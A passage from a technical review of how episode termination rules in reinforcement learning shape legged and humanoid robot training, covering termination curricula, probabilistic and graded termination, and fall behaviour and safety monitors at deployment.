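PPO learns from recent attempts and then discards them, so samples of a fallen robot disappear from its data once the robot stops falling. Off-policy algorithms such as TD3 store past steps in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly. Without early termination, a buffer filled early in training could consist largely of samples of a fallen robot, and those samples would remain in use after the policy had improved. This may be one reason TD3 failed completely without the rule in Sun and colleagues' experiments,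 while the DeepMimic walker, trained with PPO, learned without it.

Reusing data also makes mistakes in the termination signal more persistent, because a time-out stored as a failure can give the critic the same false target many times. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) studies soft actor-critic (SAC), another off-policy algorithm, in simulations with thousands of legged robots. It identifies three main reasons for SAC's earlier poor performance there: biased critic targets from incorrect handling of time-outs, badly scaled exploration at the start of training, and the slow spread of reward information on rough terrain. A comparison of termination rules with such an algorithm therefore has to handle time-outs correctly, or the error could look like an effect of the rule.

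## Limits that change during training or act by chance

A strict termination limit prevents long stretches of useless practice early in training, but later it can stop a skilled policy from practising recoveries. With one fixed threshold, the programmer has to compromise between these effects. Alternatively, the code can change the threshold during training, or let the episode continue with some probability after the robot crosses it.

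### From a strict limit to a loose one

Babadi, Naderi and Hämäläinen (2019), in *Self-Imitation Learning of Locomotion Movements through Termination Curriculum*, started with a strict limit and relaxed it. They trained simulated characters to copy a walking cycle that a search algorithm had produced in under five minutes, so they needed no recorded motion. Their reward, which is nearly the same as DeepMimic's, combines imitation with a term for walking at 1 m/s and always lies between 0 and 1. An episode ends when the reward on any single step falls below a limit, which drops steadily from 0.75 to 0.5 during training.

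A limit on total reward lets a small error in one term make up for a large error in another. Suppose imitation counts for 70% of the reward and speed for 30%. A character that stands still gets only exp(−2.5) = 0.08 for speed, which adds 0.02 to the total. Even with a perfect pose, its reward is 0.72, so the 0.75 limit ends the episode. Under the 0.5 limit, the character could stand still as long as its imitation reward stayed above 0.68. The 0.75 limit therefore rules out standing still, an easy but useless solution, early in training, when the policy is most likely to settle on it.

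Babadi and colleagues compared this schedule with fixed limits of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 and with no termination at all. They tested all five conditions on a four-legged wolf and two bipeds, an orc and a "mech", with five runs for each combination. Every run used a newly generated walking cycle.

For both bipeds, the changing limit gave the highest average reward and consistent results across the five runs. The fixed limit of 0.75 was unstable. Babadi and colleagues attribute this to its small margin, since a slight disturbance was enough to end an episode. The changing limit starts at the same value but begins to relax immediately.

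The wolf did about equally well with the schedule and with the fixed 0.75 limit. A quadruped can avoid falling under many policies, even random ones, so the wolf earned high rewards from the start and had less to gain from a changing limit.

The published curves appear to show reward during training, which complicates the comparison. A strict limit raises the average if it is taken per step, by removing low-scoring steps, but lowers it if it is taken per episode, by cutting episodes short. Testing all the policies with termination switched off, as Peng and colleagues did for DeepMimic, would have avoided this problem. The experiment also didn't include the reverse schedule, from 0.5 up to 0.75, so it is stronger evidence for changing the limit than for starting with the strict one.

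### From a loose limit to a strict one

In *ASAP*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used the opposite order when training a Unitree G1 humanoid to copy athletic movements such as a footballer's jumping celebration. At first, an episode ends when the robot deviates from the reference by 1.5 m, and the code gradually tightens this limit to 0.3 m.

The limit starts generous and tightens later because of jumps. Early in training, a policy often fails when it tries to jump, and it then learns to stay on the ground to avoid the penalties for a bad landing. The generous limit gives the policy time to learn to balance before it has to follow the motion closely.

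The termination penalty in *ASAP* shows why a policy might stop attempting the motion early in training. The penalty has a weight of −200, while the weights of the eight tracking rewards add up to 7.45. If each of those rewards is at most 1, as is usual, one failure cancels the reward from about 27 steps of perfect tracking, or from about 134 steps by a policy that earns a fifth of the maximum.

At 1.5 m, the limit hardly restricts the robot. The G1 is 1.35 m tall, and if it topples stiffly from a stand, its pelvis moves only about 1.1 m, so a separate test would have to detect most falls. The final limit of 0.3 m is strict enough to require a jump. If the reference pelvis rises by 0.4 m, a robot that stays on the ground fails this limit, though it would pass the 1.5 m one. By the time the limit is this strict, the robot should be able to balance, and staying on the ground no longer lets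 it avoid the penalty.

The main comparisons in *ASAP* test a learned correction for differences between the simulator and the real robot, so they don't measure the schedule's effect. Li and colleagues' work with fixed thresholds gives mixed evidence for a strict final stage. They recommend tight limits for single acrobatic motions, but looser limits eventually did better on everyday movements.

Starting with a strict limit keeps an untrained policy close to the reference, where its samples are useful, but an unstable body may get only very short attempts. In an extreme case, *KungfuAthleteBot* started some robots on the ground with no tolerance for tracking errors, and every episode lasted a single step. Starting with a loose limit lets the robot make larger errors before the episode ends, but it can fill the batch with hopeless attempts. The policy may also learn a movement that the later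 limit forbids and then have to unlearn it.

A programmer can also switch on entire termination conditions late in training. *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a wheeled robot to perform stunts, with failure conditions that include hard landings, excessive wheel speed and motors pushed past their power rating. For some tasks, the code activates termination terms after a set number of policy updates. For guided tracking, it activates them a number of updates after the robot has succeeded in following the reference.

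### Letting progress set the schedule

A schedule that waits for success adapts to the robot, but the code needs a reliable measure of success. An average tracking error can be badly misleading. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2026) analyses a common rule that raises the difficulty of training once the average error over all joints and time steps drops below a threshold. Suppose one of J joints misses its target by an angle e for a fraction ρ of the motion, and every other error is at most ε. Then

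average error ≤ ρe/J + ε

If one of ten joints is off by 59 degrees (1.03 rad) during 30% of the motion, it adds only 0.3 × 1.03/10 = 0.03 rad to the average error. With a threshold of 0.25 rad and small errors elsewhere, the robot would still pass even if one joint were off by several radians, which is more than it can physically turn.

A low average joint error can hide a large error in one joint. One robot that was supposed to lift a leg kept both feet on the ground, and its hip missed the target by 59 degrees (about 1.03 rad), but its average joint error was only 0.06 to 0.07 rad. Requiring the robot not to fall didn't help, because it stayed upright with both feet down. If a rule based on these two checks also controlled a termination limit, the limit would change before the robot had learned the movement. Checking the worst joint instead of the average would catch the error.

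Fixed limits can also produce a progression without a schedule for the programmer to tune. In the simulated skateboarding task, most early episodes end because the robot's foot slides more than 5 cm on the board. Once the robot can keep its foot in place, the board travels farther, and more episodes end because it leaves the permitted area. Soenessardien and colleagues describe this as an implicit curriculum from stance control to locomotion. However, the most common cause of failure would probably change whenever a robot solves one problem and encounters the next, so the change doesn't show that the limits made learning faster.

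### How the width of a limit affects style

In motion imitation, the termination threshold also determines how far the finished movement can differ from the reference. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning and Exploring Motor Skills with Spacetime Bounds*, tested this by removing the imitation reward. Their character earns 1 on every step that it stays within certain distances of the reference pose. If it leaves this permitted region, it earns 0 and the episode ends. Their standard limits are:

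- 0.2 m along each axis for the centre of mass
- 0.7 rad (40 degrees) for the orientation of the root and each joint
- 0.5 m for the hands and feet, measured relative to the body

With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, a character that stays within the limits forever has a return of 20, whatever path it takes. An upright walk and a slouching one have the same return if both stay within the limits, so copying the reference more closely than survival requires does not increase the return.

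Physics may restrict motion much more than the limits alone do. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a point that moves along a line and can accelerate at up to 2 m/s². It has to start and finish at rest in the same place, five seconds apart, so it can get at most 3.1 m away. They also require it to pass through a two-metre-wide window on one side after 1.7 seconds and a matching window on the other side after 3.3 seconds. The paths that remain possible occupy a much narrower band than the windows.

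When Ma and colleagues widened the limits for walking, the gait became more relaxed, but very loose limits hardly changed a cartwheel. Very tight limits made training the cartwheel fail. Physics constrains a cartwheel so much that limits on the centre of mass and the root's orientation were enough to teach it. These comparisons rely on watching the animations, not on a measurement of style.

Loose limits also leave room for a separate reward that encourages a particular style. Ma and colleagues rewarded characters for using more or less kinetic energy, or for taking up less space. They first combined these style rewards with an ordinary imitation reward, without the spacetime bounds. They tried four weightings on each of four combinations of movement and style:

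| Result | Number of the 16 settings |
|---|---|
| No visible style | 5 |
| Slight or odd style | 2 |
| Unstable movement | 2 |
| Failed | 7 |

The two rewards conflict because changing the style moves the character away from the reference. With the bounds added, the character learned a stylised movement at every weighting without failing, though the imitation reward still weakened the style a little.

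The bounds also prevent the policy from skipping a difficult part of a motion. In a break dance with two full jumping turns, a character trained with only an imitation reward left out the turns, whereas characters trained with the bounds performed them. Without the bounds, a policy that skips a turn loses some reward only while the turn lasts, but with them, skipping the turn ends the episode, so the policy loses all later reward too.

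Ma and colleagues report that learning to walk took 4.1 million samples, compared with 23.8 million for DeepMimic, while learning a backflip took 41.2 million, compared with 31.2 million. The limits alone can't explain why walking took fewer samples, because the policy also outputs corrections to the reference joint angles, which Ma and colleagues say speeds up learning, and training starts more often from difficult parts of the motion. Their limits stayed fixed during training, and they suggested adaptive limits as future work.

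### Ending an episode at random

An ordinary threshold of 25 cm ends the episode as soon as the error exceeds it. *Stubborn* makes termination random for a humanoid that copies motions. While the height of the robot's base is off by more than 0.25 m or its orientation by more than 90 degrees, the code ends the episode with a probability of 0.005 on each step. The probability returns to zero once the robot is back within both limits. A robot that stays outside the limits continues for 200 steps on average, or four seconds at 50 steps a second. The researchers chose this duration to match the time a fallen robot needs to recover.

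The probability determines how much a robot loses by ignoring the reference. A robot that stays outside the limits is in the same position as one whose gait risks a fall on every step, so the same formula gives its value. The table shows this value as a share of what it would be with no risk of termination, calculated for γ = 0.99, next to the errors measured with each setting:

| Probability p | Average time before termination | Share of value kept | Body position error | Joint angle error |
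|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No termination for errors | 100% | 56.3 mm | 0.099 rad |
| 0.005 | 4 s | 67% | 48.9 mm | 0.117 rad |
| 0.01 | 2 s | 50% | 50.7 mm | 0.115 rad |
| 0.05 | 0.4 s | 17% | 52.5 mm | 0.117 rad |

Without the risk (p = 0), the body position error was 15% higher than at the default setting, but the joint error was the lowest of all. The researchers observed that this policy tended to replace difficult passages with simpler movements that were easier to keep stable. This fits the calculation, since the robot can then stay outside the limits forever without losing later reward.

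The differences among the three nonzero settings are small. The paper plots variation between checkpoints within a run, not between separate runs, so the results can't show which of the three is best. The table also has no row for p = 1, the ordinary rule that ends an episode at once.

Random termination makes it harder for the policy to exploit the grace period, because any step outside the limits could end the episode. In tests with a fixed deadline, an episode ended only after 200 consecutive steps outside the limits. The policy sometimes stood still while the reference moved through a difficult passage, then rejoined it before the deadline.

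However, random termination makes it harder to tell which parts of a motion are difficult for the robot. Some training code starts more episodes at the points where earlier ones ended, but a randomly terminated episode may end seconds after the point where the robot failed. *Stubborn* therefore selects starting points by average tracking error. In an ablation, this lowered the joint error by only about 1%.

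### Constraints as Terminations

*Stubborn* applies the same risk to a small violation and a large one. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, make the risk grow with the violation. Their method, Constraints as Terminations, applies to more than 60 constraints on a four-legged robot, including limits on torque, joint speed and posture. It works as follows:

1. After each step, the code measures how far the robot has exceeded each limit. This is the violation c, which is zero if the robot is within the limit.
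2. It divides c by m, a moving average of the largest violation in each recent batch, and caps the result at 1.
3. It multiplies the result by a maximum probability p_max, which the programmer sets for that constraint.
4. It takes the largest of these values over all the constraints as the termination probability δ.
5. It scales the current and future reward by 1 − δ, the chance of surviving the step, and continues the simulation.

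In symbols,

δ = max over all constraints of [p_max · min(c/m, 1)]

and the critic's target becomes

y = (1 − δ) · (r + γV(next))

The factor 1 − δ replaces the on-off switch in the ordinary target and can take any value from 0 to 1. *Stubborn* draws a random number to decide whether the episode ends. The code here instead applies the average effect of that draw, so the same violation always has the same effect for given values of m and p_max.

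Take a knee motor with a torque limit of 3 newton-metres (Nm), the limit Chane-Sane and colleagues used. Suppose the largest recent violations average 2 Nm, p_max is 0.25, and the robot earns 1 per step with γ = 0.99 and V(next) = 100. The reward and discounted future value then add up to 100:

| Torque | Violation | δ | Expected return lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 Nm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.6 Nm | 0.6 Nm | 0.075 | 7.5 |
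| 5.0 Nm | 2 Nm | 0.25 | 25 |
| 7.0 Nm | 4 Nm | 0.25 | 25 |

The losses compound while the violation lasts. After 20 steps at 3.6 Nm, which take less than half a second, the robot keeps only 0.925²⁰ = 21% of any later reward. A brief spike therefore loses little reward, but a sustained overload loses nearly as much as an ordinary termination. Lowering the torque reduces the loss immediately, so the policy can learn to return to the permitted range. An ordinary rule would end the episode before the policy could practise this.

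Enforcement also becomes stricter during training, although the 3 Nm limit never changes. For most constraints, Chane-Sane and colleagues raise p_max from 0.05 to 0.25, so the penalty for a torque of 3.6 Nm is initially only 1.5 in the example. The value of m also falls as the robot improves. If the largest violations shrink to 0.8 Nm, the penalty for the same torque is 18.75 at the final p_max. As in *ASAP*, the robot has room to explore first and faces stricter enforcement later.

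The code uses only the largest termination probability, so the robot gains nothing by correcting a smaller violation until it has reduced the larger one. The method also assumes that rewards are never negative. If they were, the policy could gain by breaking limits on purpose, just as a policy under an ordinary termination rule could gain by falling.

Some constraints can still remove all future reward at once. Chane-Sane and colleagues set p_max to 1 for contact with the base or a knee and for excessive force on a foot. If the code records contact as yes or no, any such contact gives δ = 1. The foot limit of 50 N is also called a "hard constraint", but exceeding it doesn't always remove all future reward. If the largest recent violations average 40 N, a force of 60 N exceeds the limit by 10 N and gives δ = 0.25, while a force of 90 N or more gives δ = 1.

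Even then, δ = 1 ends only the reward, and the simulation continues. Chane-Sane and colleagues stress that terminations in their method are not environment resets, so keeping samples of fallen robots out of the batch requires a separate reset.

### Testing graded termination

Chane-Sane and colleagues first trained a simulated Solo-12, a light four-legged robot, to walk on flat ground. They compared their method with two stricter versions and with N-P3O, their own reproduction of an algorithm that handles constraints separately from the reward. The figures are averages over four training runs:

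| Method | Total reward | Time with a torque above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation removes all future reward | 0 | not applicable |
| Graded violations, but p_max = 1 for every constraint | 0 | not applicable |
| N-P3O | 593 | 8% |
| Constraints as Terminations | 683 | 0.5% |

The first version imitates the rule of Sun and colleagues, which had worked on simpler bodies with fewer constraints but failed completely here. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that an untrained robot always violates some constraint, so the policy never receives useful feedback. If every action leads to a return of zero, the policy can't learn which actions are better.

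The second version shows that graded violations also need a low cap. With more than 60 constraints, an untrained robot is likely to be close to its recent worst on at least one of them, so if p_max is 1, δ is close to 1 on almost every step. Setting p_max to 0.05 early in training leaves at least 95% of the reward on a step with only soft violations, so training can still favor better actions over worse ones.

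The comparison with N-P3O is less clear-cut because the two methods didn't train on quite the same task. N-P3O struggled to learn when limits on foot timing and the number of feet on the ground were constraints, so the researchers turned those limits into rewards.

### On the real Solo-12

The hardware experiment used a course with stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as the robot's base. The policy received a map of the terrain, which the researchers looked up using motion-capture cameras to track the robot's position. They tested three versions of the method, with ten attempts at each obstacle by each of four trained policies, or 40 attempts per figure:

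| Version | Stairs, forwards | Stairs, sideways | Slope | Platform | Average time above the torque limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed as a reward | 100% | 42.5% | 97.5% | 77.5% | 0.5% |
| Speed as a constraint | 97.5% | 85% | 95% | 85% | 1.7% |
| Style limits on all terrain | 50% | 40% | 30% | 17.5% | 3.7% |

The first two versions enforce style limits only on flat ground. The code turns them off when the terrain map shows enough variation in height. One of these limits keeps the base within 0.1 rad (6 degrees) of horizontal, which suits ordinary walking, but the robot has to tilt its body to climb a platform. Enforcing the style limits everywhere reduced success on all four obstacles and increased the time above the torque limit, so a probabilistic limit can still exclude a useful movement if it applies in the wrong place.

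When the robot earned a reward for following the speed command, it often refused to climb the sideways stairs. Standing still gives up most of that reward but avoids the risk of breaking a limit. A constraint can discourage this kind of refusal.

In the second version, missing the commanded speed by more than 0.2 m/s also counts as a violation. If the robot stands still and its speed error is among the worst in the batch, δ could be 0.25 on every step. Even with a reward of 1 per step, its value would then be only 0.75/(1 − 0.99 × 0.75) = 2.9, compared with 100 for a robot that violates nothing. The robot therefore does better to attempt the stairs than to stand still, even if it sometimes exceeds another limit.

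The results fit this explanation. Success on the sideways stairs doubled, and the average time above the torque limit more than tripled. Chane-Sane and colleagues also suggest that the speed constraint made the policy more willing to explore unsafe behaviour. The same termination mechanism can therefore make a robot either more or less cautious, depending on which behaviour counts as a violation.

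The real-robot trials compared only versions of the new method, so the evidence that it beats ordinary termination comes from the simulation on flat ground. Later work has applied the method to humanoids that walk and handle objects. Soenessardien and colleagues cite the method in their skateboarding work, but they keep ordinary termination for their failure conditions and leave a formal treatment of the constraints to future work.

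## Deployment, where nothing resets the robot

When training ends, engineers copy the policy network to the robot without the code that computed rewards and reset the simulation. The network's weights no longer change, so it gives the same command for the same inputs whether or not a termination rule is running.

Switching the rule off after training is therefore very different from training without it. A policy trained without the rule has learned from different data and often from different returns. It may have settled on another movement, like the DeepMimic characters that mimed their flips on the floor. Switching the rule off after training doesn't change the policy, which is why Peng and colleagues could do it to test all their policies on equal terms.

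Within the termination limits used in training, the robot behaves as it did in simulation, apart from differences between simulated and real physics. It also keeps any caution it learned. A policy that braces because falling would have forfeited 99 in future reward still braces on the real robot, where there is no reward to lose. Engineers who want a bolder gait have to retrain the policy, unless they gave it an adjustable risk setting, as Schneider and colleagues did.

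The policy has almost no training data from states beyond the termination limits. If every training episode ends at a tilt of 57 degrees, the policy never acts at 70. The network still outputs a command there, as it does for any input, but no reward has shaped that command. Training also didn't favor soft landings over hard ones, because both came after the last reward.

Learned controllers often lack practice with ground contact by body parts other than the feet. Zhuang and Zhao note that most recent learned controllers for humanoids assume that only the feet touch the floor, and typically ignore contact with the upper body.

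### From a stumble to the floor

For the G1 humanoid, Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025), in *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use joint targets as legged_gym does. The policy sets 29 of them 50 times a second, and the low-level controller updates the torques 200 times a second:

τ = Kp · (a − q) − Kd · q̇

Here a is the target angle, q is the actual angle and q̇ is the joint's speed. The stiffness Kp pulls the joint towards the target like a spring, and the damping Kd resists the joint's movement. The formula does not depend on whether the robot is upright, so a useless target produces as much torque as a useful one.

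Suppose Kp is 100 Nm/rad, Kd is 2 Nm·s/rad, and the G1 falls forward like the stiff pole in the earlier example, with its pelvis 0.75 m above the ground. A fall might go like this:

1. The robot trips and leans 20 degrees. It has practised such stumbles, and the policy swings a leg forward to catch the body.
2. The foot lands too far back, and the lean passes 57 degrees. The simulator would have reset the robot here. The real robot has 0.13 seconds left before it hits the floor, enough for about six more policy commands and 26 torque updates.
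3. The policy sets a knee target 0.6 rad from the current angle, and the controller applies 60 Nm. In a normal stride the ground would resist the leg. Now the leg swings freely and may hit the mechanical stop at the end of the joint's range.
4. The body lands with the pelvis moving at nearly 4 m/s. If the impact forces a joint 1 rad away from its target at 5 rad/s, the controller pushes back with 110 Nm, or as much as the motor can deliver.
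5. The robot lies on its chest. If the operator is still commanding it to walk at 1 m/s, the policy goes on producing new joint targets every 0.02 seconds. The legs might kick, stiffen or barely move.

One strange command can also lead to another, because many policies, including the one in Shi and colleagues' work, receive their own previous action as an input. The commands can also be large. UniLab's *Hardware Safety Layers*, a guide to running trained policies on real robots, gives settings for the G1 robot that multiply the network's output by 2 and add the result to a default joint angle. An output of 1 therefore moves the target 2 rad (115 degrees) from the default, before the code limits it to the joint's range.

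### When the reference motion runs ahead

A robot running an imitation policy can exceed the termination limits used in training while it is still standing. Suppose a G1 is copying a dance when someone bumps into it, and it takes a second to regain its balance. If the software plays the reference motion at a constant speed, the reference may be mid-jump by then. In training, a 0.25 m limit on height error could have ended the episode. On the real robot, the policy has to respond to an unfamiliar combination of a standing body and an airborne reference.

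What a robot does after a fall depends partly on the form of its policy's output. Weng and colleagues' policy outputs corrections to the reference joint angles. Even if the corrections are zero, the joint targets follow the dance, so the motors would keep driving a fallen robot through the moves. If the floor blocks a leg for 0.2 seconds while the reference hip turns at 4 rad/s, the error grows by 0.8 rad. With the stiffness used above, the hip motor then applies an extra 80 Nm of torque, pressing the leg against the floor.

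A policy that outputs angles relative to a fixed pose doesn't replay the motion automatically, but the moving reference still affects its inputs.

A robot can cross a training limit without its policy receiving unfamiliar inputs. The HoloMotion-1 policy receives no horizontal position, so drifting 30 cm to the side doesn't change its inputs. Training would have ended the episode at 25 cm, but the deployed robot can continue its dance normally unless something is in the way.

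Sleiman and colleagues' adjustable clock avoids the growing mismatch by delaying the reference. *wbc fsm*, a third-party controller for the G1, lets the operator pause the reference manually, with separate buttons for pausing at the current frame, pausing at a specified frame and resuming. Pausing at the current frame could make things worse if the robot can't hold that pose, such as in the middle of a jump.

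### How badly a policy can fail in unfamiliar states

Reda and colleagues tested the Walker2D policy that scored 10 from unfamiliar starting poses as part of a larger experiment. They varied the starting states, not the termination rule, so their experiment only resembles the case of a robot that goes past its training limits.

The full experiment covers several benchmark bodies and intermediate spreads, in which each joint could start anywhere within a fixed share of its limits. Narrow training starts kept every joint within 0.1 rad of zero, while matching starts used the same spread as the test. The scores are averages over ten runs:

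| Body | Share of joint limits | Trained on narrow starts | Trained on matching starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 0.3 | 644 | 2,359 |
| Walker2D | 0.5 | 199 | 1,793 |
| Walker2D | 0.7 | 61 | 1,256 |
| Walker2D | 1.0 | 9.8 | 585 |
| Hopper | 0.2 | 1,287 | 1,623 |
| Hopper | 0.4 | 397 | 995 |
| Ant | 1.0 | 1,647 | 3,139 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.0 | 2,118 | 2,002 |

The first Walker2D row is the most informative. A policy trained on the wider starts scored almost as well on them as on the original task (2,359 against 2,459), so the wider starts were hardly more difficult. But when tested on the wider starts, the policy trained on narrow starts scored 73% less than the one trained on wider starts.

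The effect depends on the body. The four-legged Ant lost about half its score, while HalfCheetah did slightly better with narrow training. Reda and colleagues note that both bodies are stable after they fall to the ground, so they quickly settle into similar states from many different starts. An upright humanoid lacks this advantage.

These scores can't predict how a particular robot will behave after a fall. The test changed joint angles, while a fall also involves large tilts, high speeds and new contacts. A policy trained on narrow starts could still reach some of the wider positions during an episode, whereas a termination rule prevents any practice beyond its limit.

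The training limits don't necessarily mark the point where recovery becomes impossible, either. Duburcq and colleagues would ideally have started the Atalante exoskeleton from every recoverable state, but that set depends on the best policy, so it isn't known in advance. They used standing, walking and turning motions with random noise instead. A robot that passes a training limit may therefore fall even though a policy with more practice could have kept it upright.

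### Joint loads and impacts during a fall

Shi and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of what an ordinary policy does during a fall. They made a simulated G1 fall in 162 situations. They pushed it with up to 750 newtons while it stood, pushed it while it walked, or disabled one motor in its left leg. They ran each situation about 100 times with each control method.

Their ordinary policy could stand and walk, and its rewards made it somewhat resistant to pushes, but it had no special training for falls. They compared it with holding the default pose and with switching off all motor torque. They measured contact forces, the kinetic energy of the body parts, and how fast joints moved into the last 5% of their range.

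The joint formula shows how these methods differ. It also describes damping, a common emergency mode that Shi and colleagues didn't include:

| Method | Torque at each joint | Result in the simulated falls |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | Kp(a − q) − Kd · q̇, with changing targets | Higher contact forces and harder hits on joint stops than holding the pose |
| Default pose | Kp(a − q) − Kd · q̇, with fixed targets | Gentlest on the joint stops |
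| Damping | −Kd · q̇ | Not included |
| Zero torque | 0 | Worst on all three measures |

So the ordinary policy did more harm than holding the default pose. A likely reason is that the policy kept swinging the limbs towards new targets, while the default pose kept most joints away from their stops. The default pose had only a slight advantage in contact force, however, and both did better than letting the robot collapse.

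*Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) found that letting a G1 fall with zero torque produced the highest accelerations and joint forces of the methods compared, with several force peaks above 400 newtons.

A policy trained specifically to fall can do better than any of these methods. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that their policy reduced peak contact forces by 68.3% and peak joint torques by 78.4% compared with unprotected falls. The real G1 can't measure contact forces, so at least the force figure presumably comes from simulation.

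None of these comparisons isolates early termination. Isolating it would require training two otherwise identical policies, one with the rule and one without, and letting both fall. Shi and colleagues also measured damage during the fall itself, so their results don't show whether an ordinary policy keeps thrashing once the robot is on the floor.

### Restoring the rule as a monitor

Deployment software can reintroduce the termination rule in another form. A monitor checks the robot's state while the policy runs, and the software switches the motors to a passive mode if a reading exceeds a limit. The policy then no longer controls the robot, though the robot still has to fall.

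Tilt is the easiest limit to carry over from simulation to a real robot. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.terminations* has a function, bad_orientation, that ends a simulated episode based on a limit angle. A real robot can make the same check with its motion sensor. UniLab recommends a monitor that reports a fault whenever roll or pitch leaves the permitted range.

Other limits are harder to restore because they rely on information that is available in the simulator but not on the robot. Duburcq and colleagues left pelvis height out of their policy's inputs because Atalante can't estimate it reliably without sensors that observe its surroundings. According to Meng and colleagues, the G1's onboard readings include neither its position in the world nor contact forces, so that robot can't directly use a rule based on torso contact or a 25 cm position error.

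Robot makers describe several passive modes. FFTAI's *Security Protection State*, part of the manual for Fourier's humanoids, describes one that damps all the joints for two seconds and then cuts their torque to zero. Some of the controllers switch to it automatically when they detect that the robot is outside a controllable range. Two seconds should cover most falls, because the stiff pole takes just over one second to topple from a lean of 3 degrees.

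Unitree's public instructions for running trained policies on its robots don't mention an automatic tilt check, although the controller's code may contain one. The operator can also press a button combination, listed on the *G1 developer remote control* page, that switches the robot to damping and works as an emergency stop even in debug mode. But people take roughly a quarter of a second to react, and the falling robot in the earlier example hits the ground 0.13 seconds after it reaches 57 degrees. An operator who waits until that angle to react can stop the robot thrashing on the floor but can't soften the impact.

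UniLab also recommends that the software check commands by rejecting non-finite values, keeping joint targets within their range and limiting how quickly they change. These checks catch software faults and can restrain violent movements, but they don't detect a fall, because a policy can send smooth, valid targets to a robot lying on its back.

A watchdog responds when commands stop arriving. zeulewan, a G1 user who publishes deployment notes, runs the controller on a Mac connected to the robot by Ethernet. If the cable came out during a step, UniLab's watchdog would either hold the last safe target or enter a safe state. Holding the target could leave the robot frozen on one leg, so the safer option depends on when the connection fails. UniLab recommends testing the response by deliberately cutting the policy's commands before connecting the safety layer to the motors. Its software doesn't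 include a production version of these protections.

### Stopping too late or too early

Setting a tilt monitor's limit lower gives more warning before a fall but causes more false alarms. For the stiff forward fall, a limit of 30 degrees leaves 0.32 seconds before impact, 57 degrees leaves 0.13 seconds, and 75 degrees leaves 0.06 seconds.

The right limit also depends on training. If the policy learned to recover from leans of 40 degrees, a monitor set at 30 will cut off those recoveries and cause falls that the policy could have prevented. If the monitor is set at 75 degrees but training episodes ended at 57, the policy stays in control for another 0.08 seconds, or four commands, in states it never practised. Using the same angle for both avoids these mismatches, but the monitor, like the tilt rule in training, still doesn't detect buckling knees.

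Meng and colleagues replaced the fixed angle with a small neural network that predicts falls. The network receives the robot's tilt, rotation rate, and joint positions and speeds. Its memory lets it respond to how these readings change over time. In principle, it can therefore distinguish a robot that is catching itself from one that is still accelerating towards the floor.

The predictor's training data came from 81,920 simulated runs of a walking policy under disturbances such as pushes, slips, obstacles and sensor noise. The first two-thirds of the time before impact counted as safe, and the last 100 milliseconds as falling. The period in between was left out, because it is hard to say exactly when a fall becomes unavoidable.

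The safe label deliberately covers some unstable moments so that the predictor learns not to interrupt vigorous but controlled movements. Meng and colleagues report a false alarm rate below 0.1%. This labeling also shortens the warning. In the stiff fall, the last 100 milliseconds begin at a tilt of 64 degrees, by which point a simple 57-degree monitor would already have reacted, although the predictor may warn before that window starts.

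### When the stop causes the fall

Damping slows the joints but can't hold the robot up. If a bent knee carries a load of 20 Nm and the damping is 5 Nm·s/rad, the knee folds at about 4 rad/s and bends another 90 degrees in 0.4 seconds. A standing robot that enters this mode because of a faulty sensor will fall even though nothing was wrong with its balance.

Instructions for real robots warn that a robot can fall when a user stops its controller. *trackerLabDeploy unitree*, a third-party program for running policies on Unitree robots, tells users that the exit button puts the robot into damping mode and it will fall. Another guide, *unitree g1*, explains that the robot goes limp when a user disables its built-in control service, and recommends supporting it from a gantry because it could fall and damage itself. FFTAI's manual lists the protection mode as available for a hanging robot but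 not for a standing one.

The best response also depends on who or what is at risk. UniLab recommends a button that lets the operator cut all torque at any time. That makes sense if a moving arm is about to hit someone, but cutting torque did worst in the falls Shi and colleagues studied. Atalante has a person strapped into it, so Duburcq and colleagues treat their termination rules as a supplement to strict runtime safety guarantees.

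### Robots hanging in the air

A robot can move violently while staying roughly upright, so a tilt monitor may not respond. Engineers often hang a humanoid from a frame while they start its software. If they start a walking policy before the feet reach the ground, a leg movement that would normally steady the trunk meets no resistance from the floor and may set the body swinging. The policy then reacts to the swing with more leg movements.

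This seems to have happened to a Unitree H1 in 2025. Cix Liv, whose team develops remotely piloted fighting robots, posted a video of the robot thrashing violently. According to VnExpress's *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*, he later blamed human error, saying the team had run a full-body policy while the robot's feet were off the ground. This is the operator's own account, not an independent finding. In a similar video from May 2025, an H1 thrashed while hanging from a crane in a Chinese factory, and the cause remains unclear.

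Early termination probably played little part in Liv's incident, if his explanation is right. A hanging robot can be well within the usual posture limits. More likely, the policy had no practice at hanging in the air, because ordinary walking episodes start with the robot on or near the ground.

Unitree's instructions avoid this state by fixing the order of the steps. When users rehearse a deployment in simulation, an elastic band holds the robot up. They command the robot to stand, lower it until its feet touch the ground, start the policy, and only then release the band.

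### Robots that are allowed to fall

If a policy can get up after a fall, a monitor that switches it off after every fall would prevent it from doing so. Such a robot needs wider limits, or a monitor that distinguishes recoverable falls from dangerous ones. The hardware may still impose its own limits. In *ReLoco* (2026), researchers disturbed a real humanoid while it walked and ran. In one walking trial and three running trials, the robot fell, got up and resumed its commanded movement. In another running trial, a kick immediately triggered the robot's hardware protection, which ended the trial before the policy could attempt a recovery.

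## Training that continues after a fall

Removing the rule that ends an episode when the robot falls doesn't teach a robot to get up in an ordinary walking set-up. If every episode starts with the robot standing, it is on the ground only after it falls, and it spends less time there as it learns to walk. The walking reward also provides little guidance for getting up. Lying still can earn more than a clumsy attempt to rise, which incurs penalties for torque, joint speed and collisions.

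Researchers who want a robot to recover from falls start some episodes with the robot on the ground, add rewards that increase as it rises, and give it enough time to get up before a reset.

### Different rules for walking and recovery

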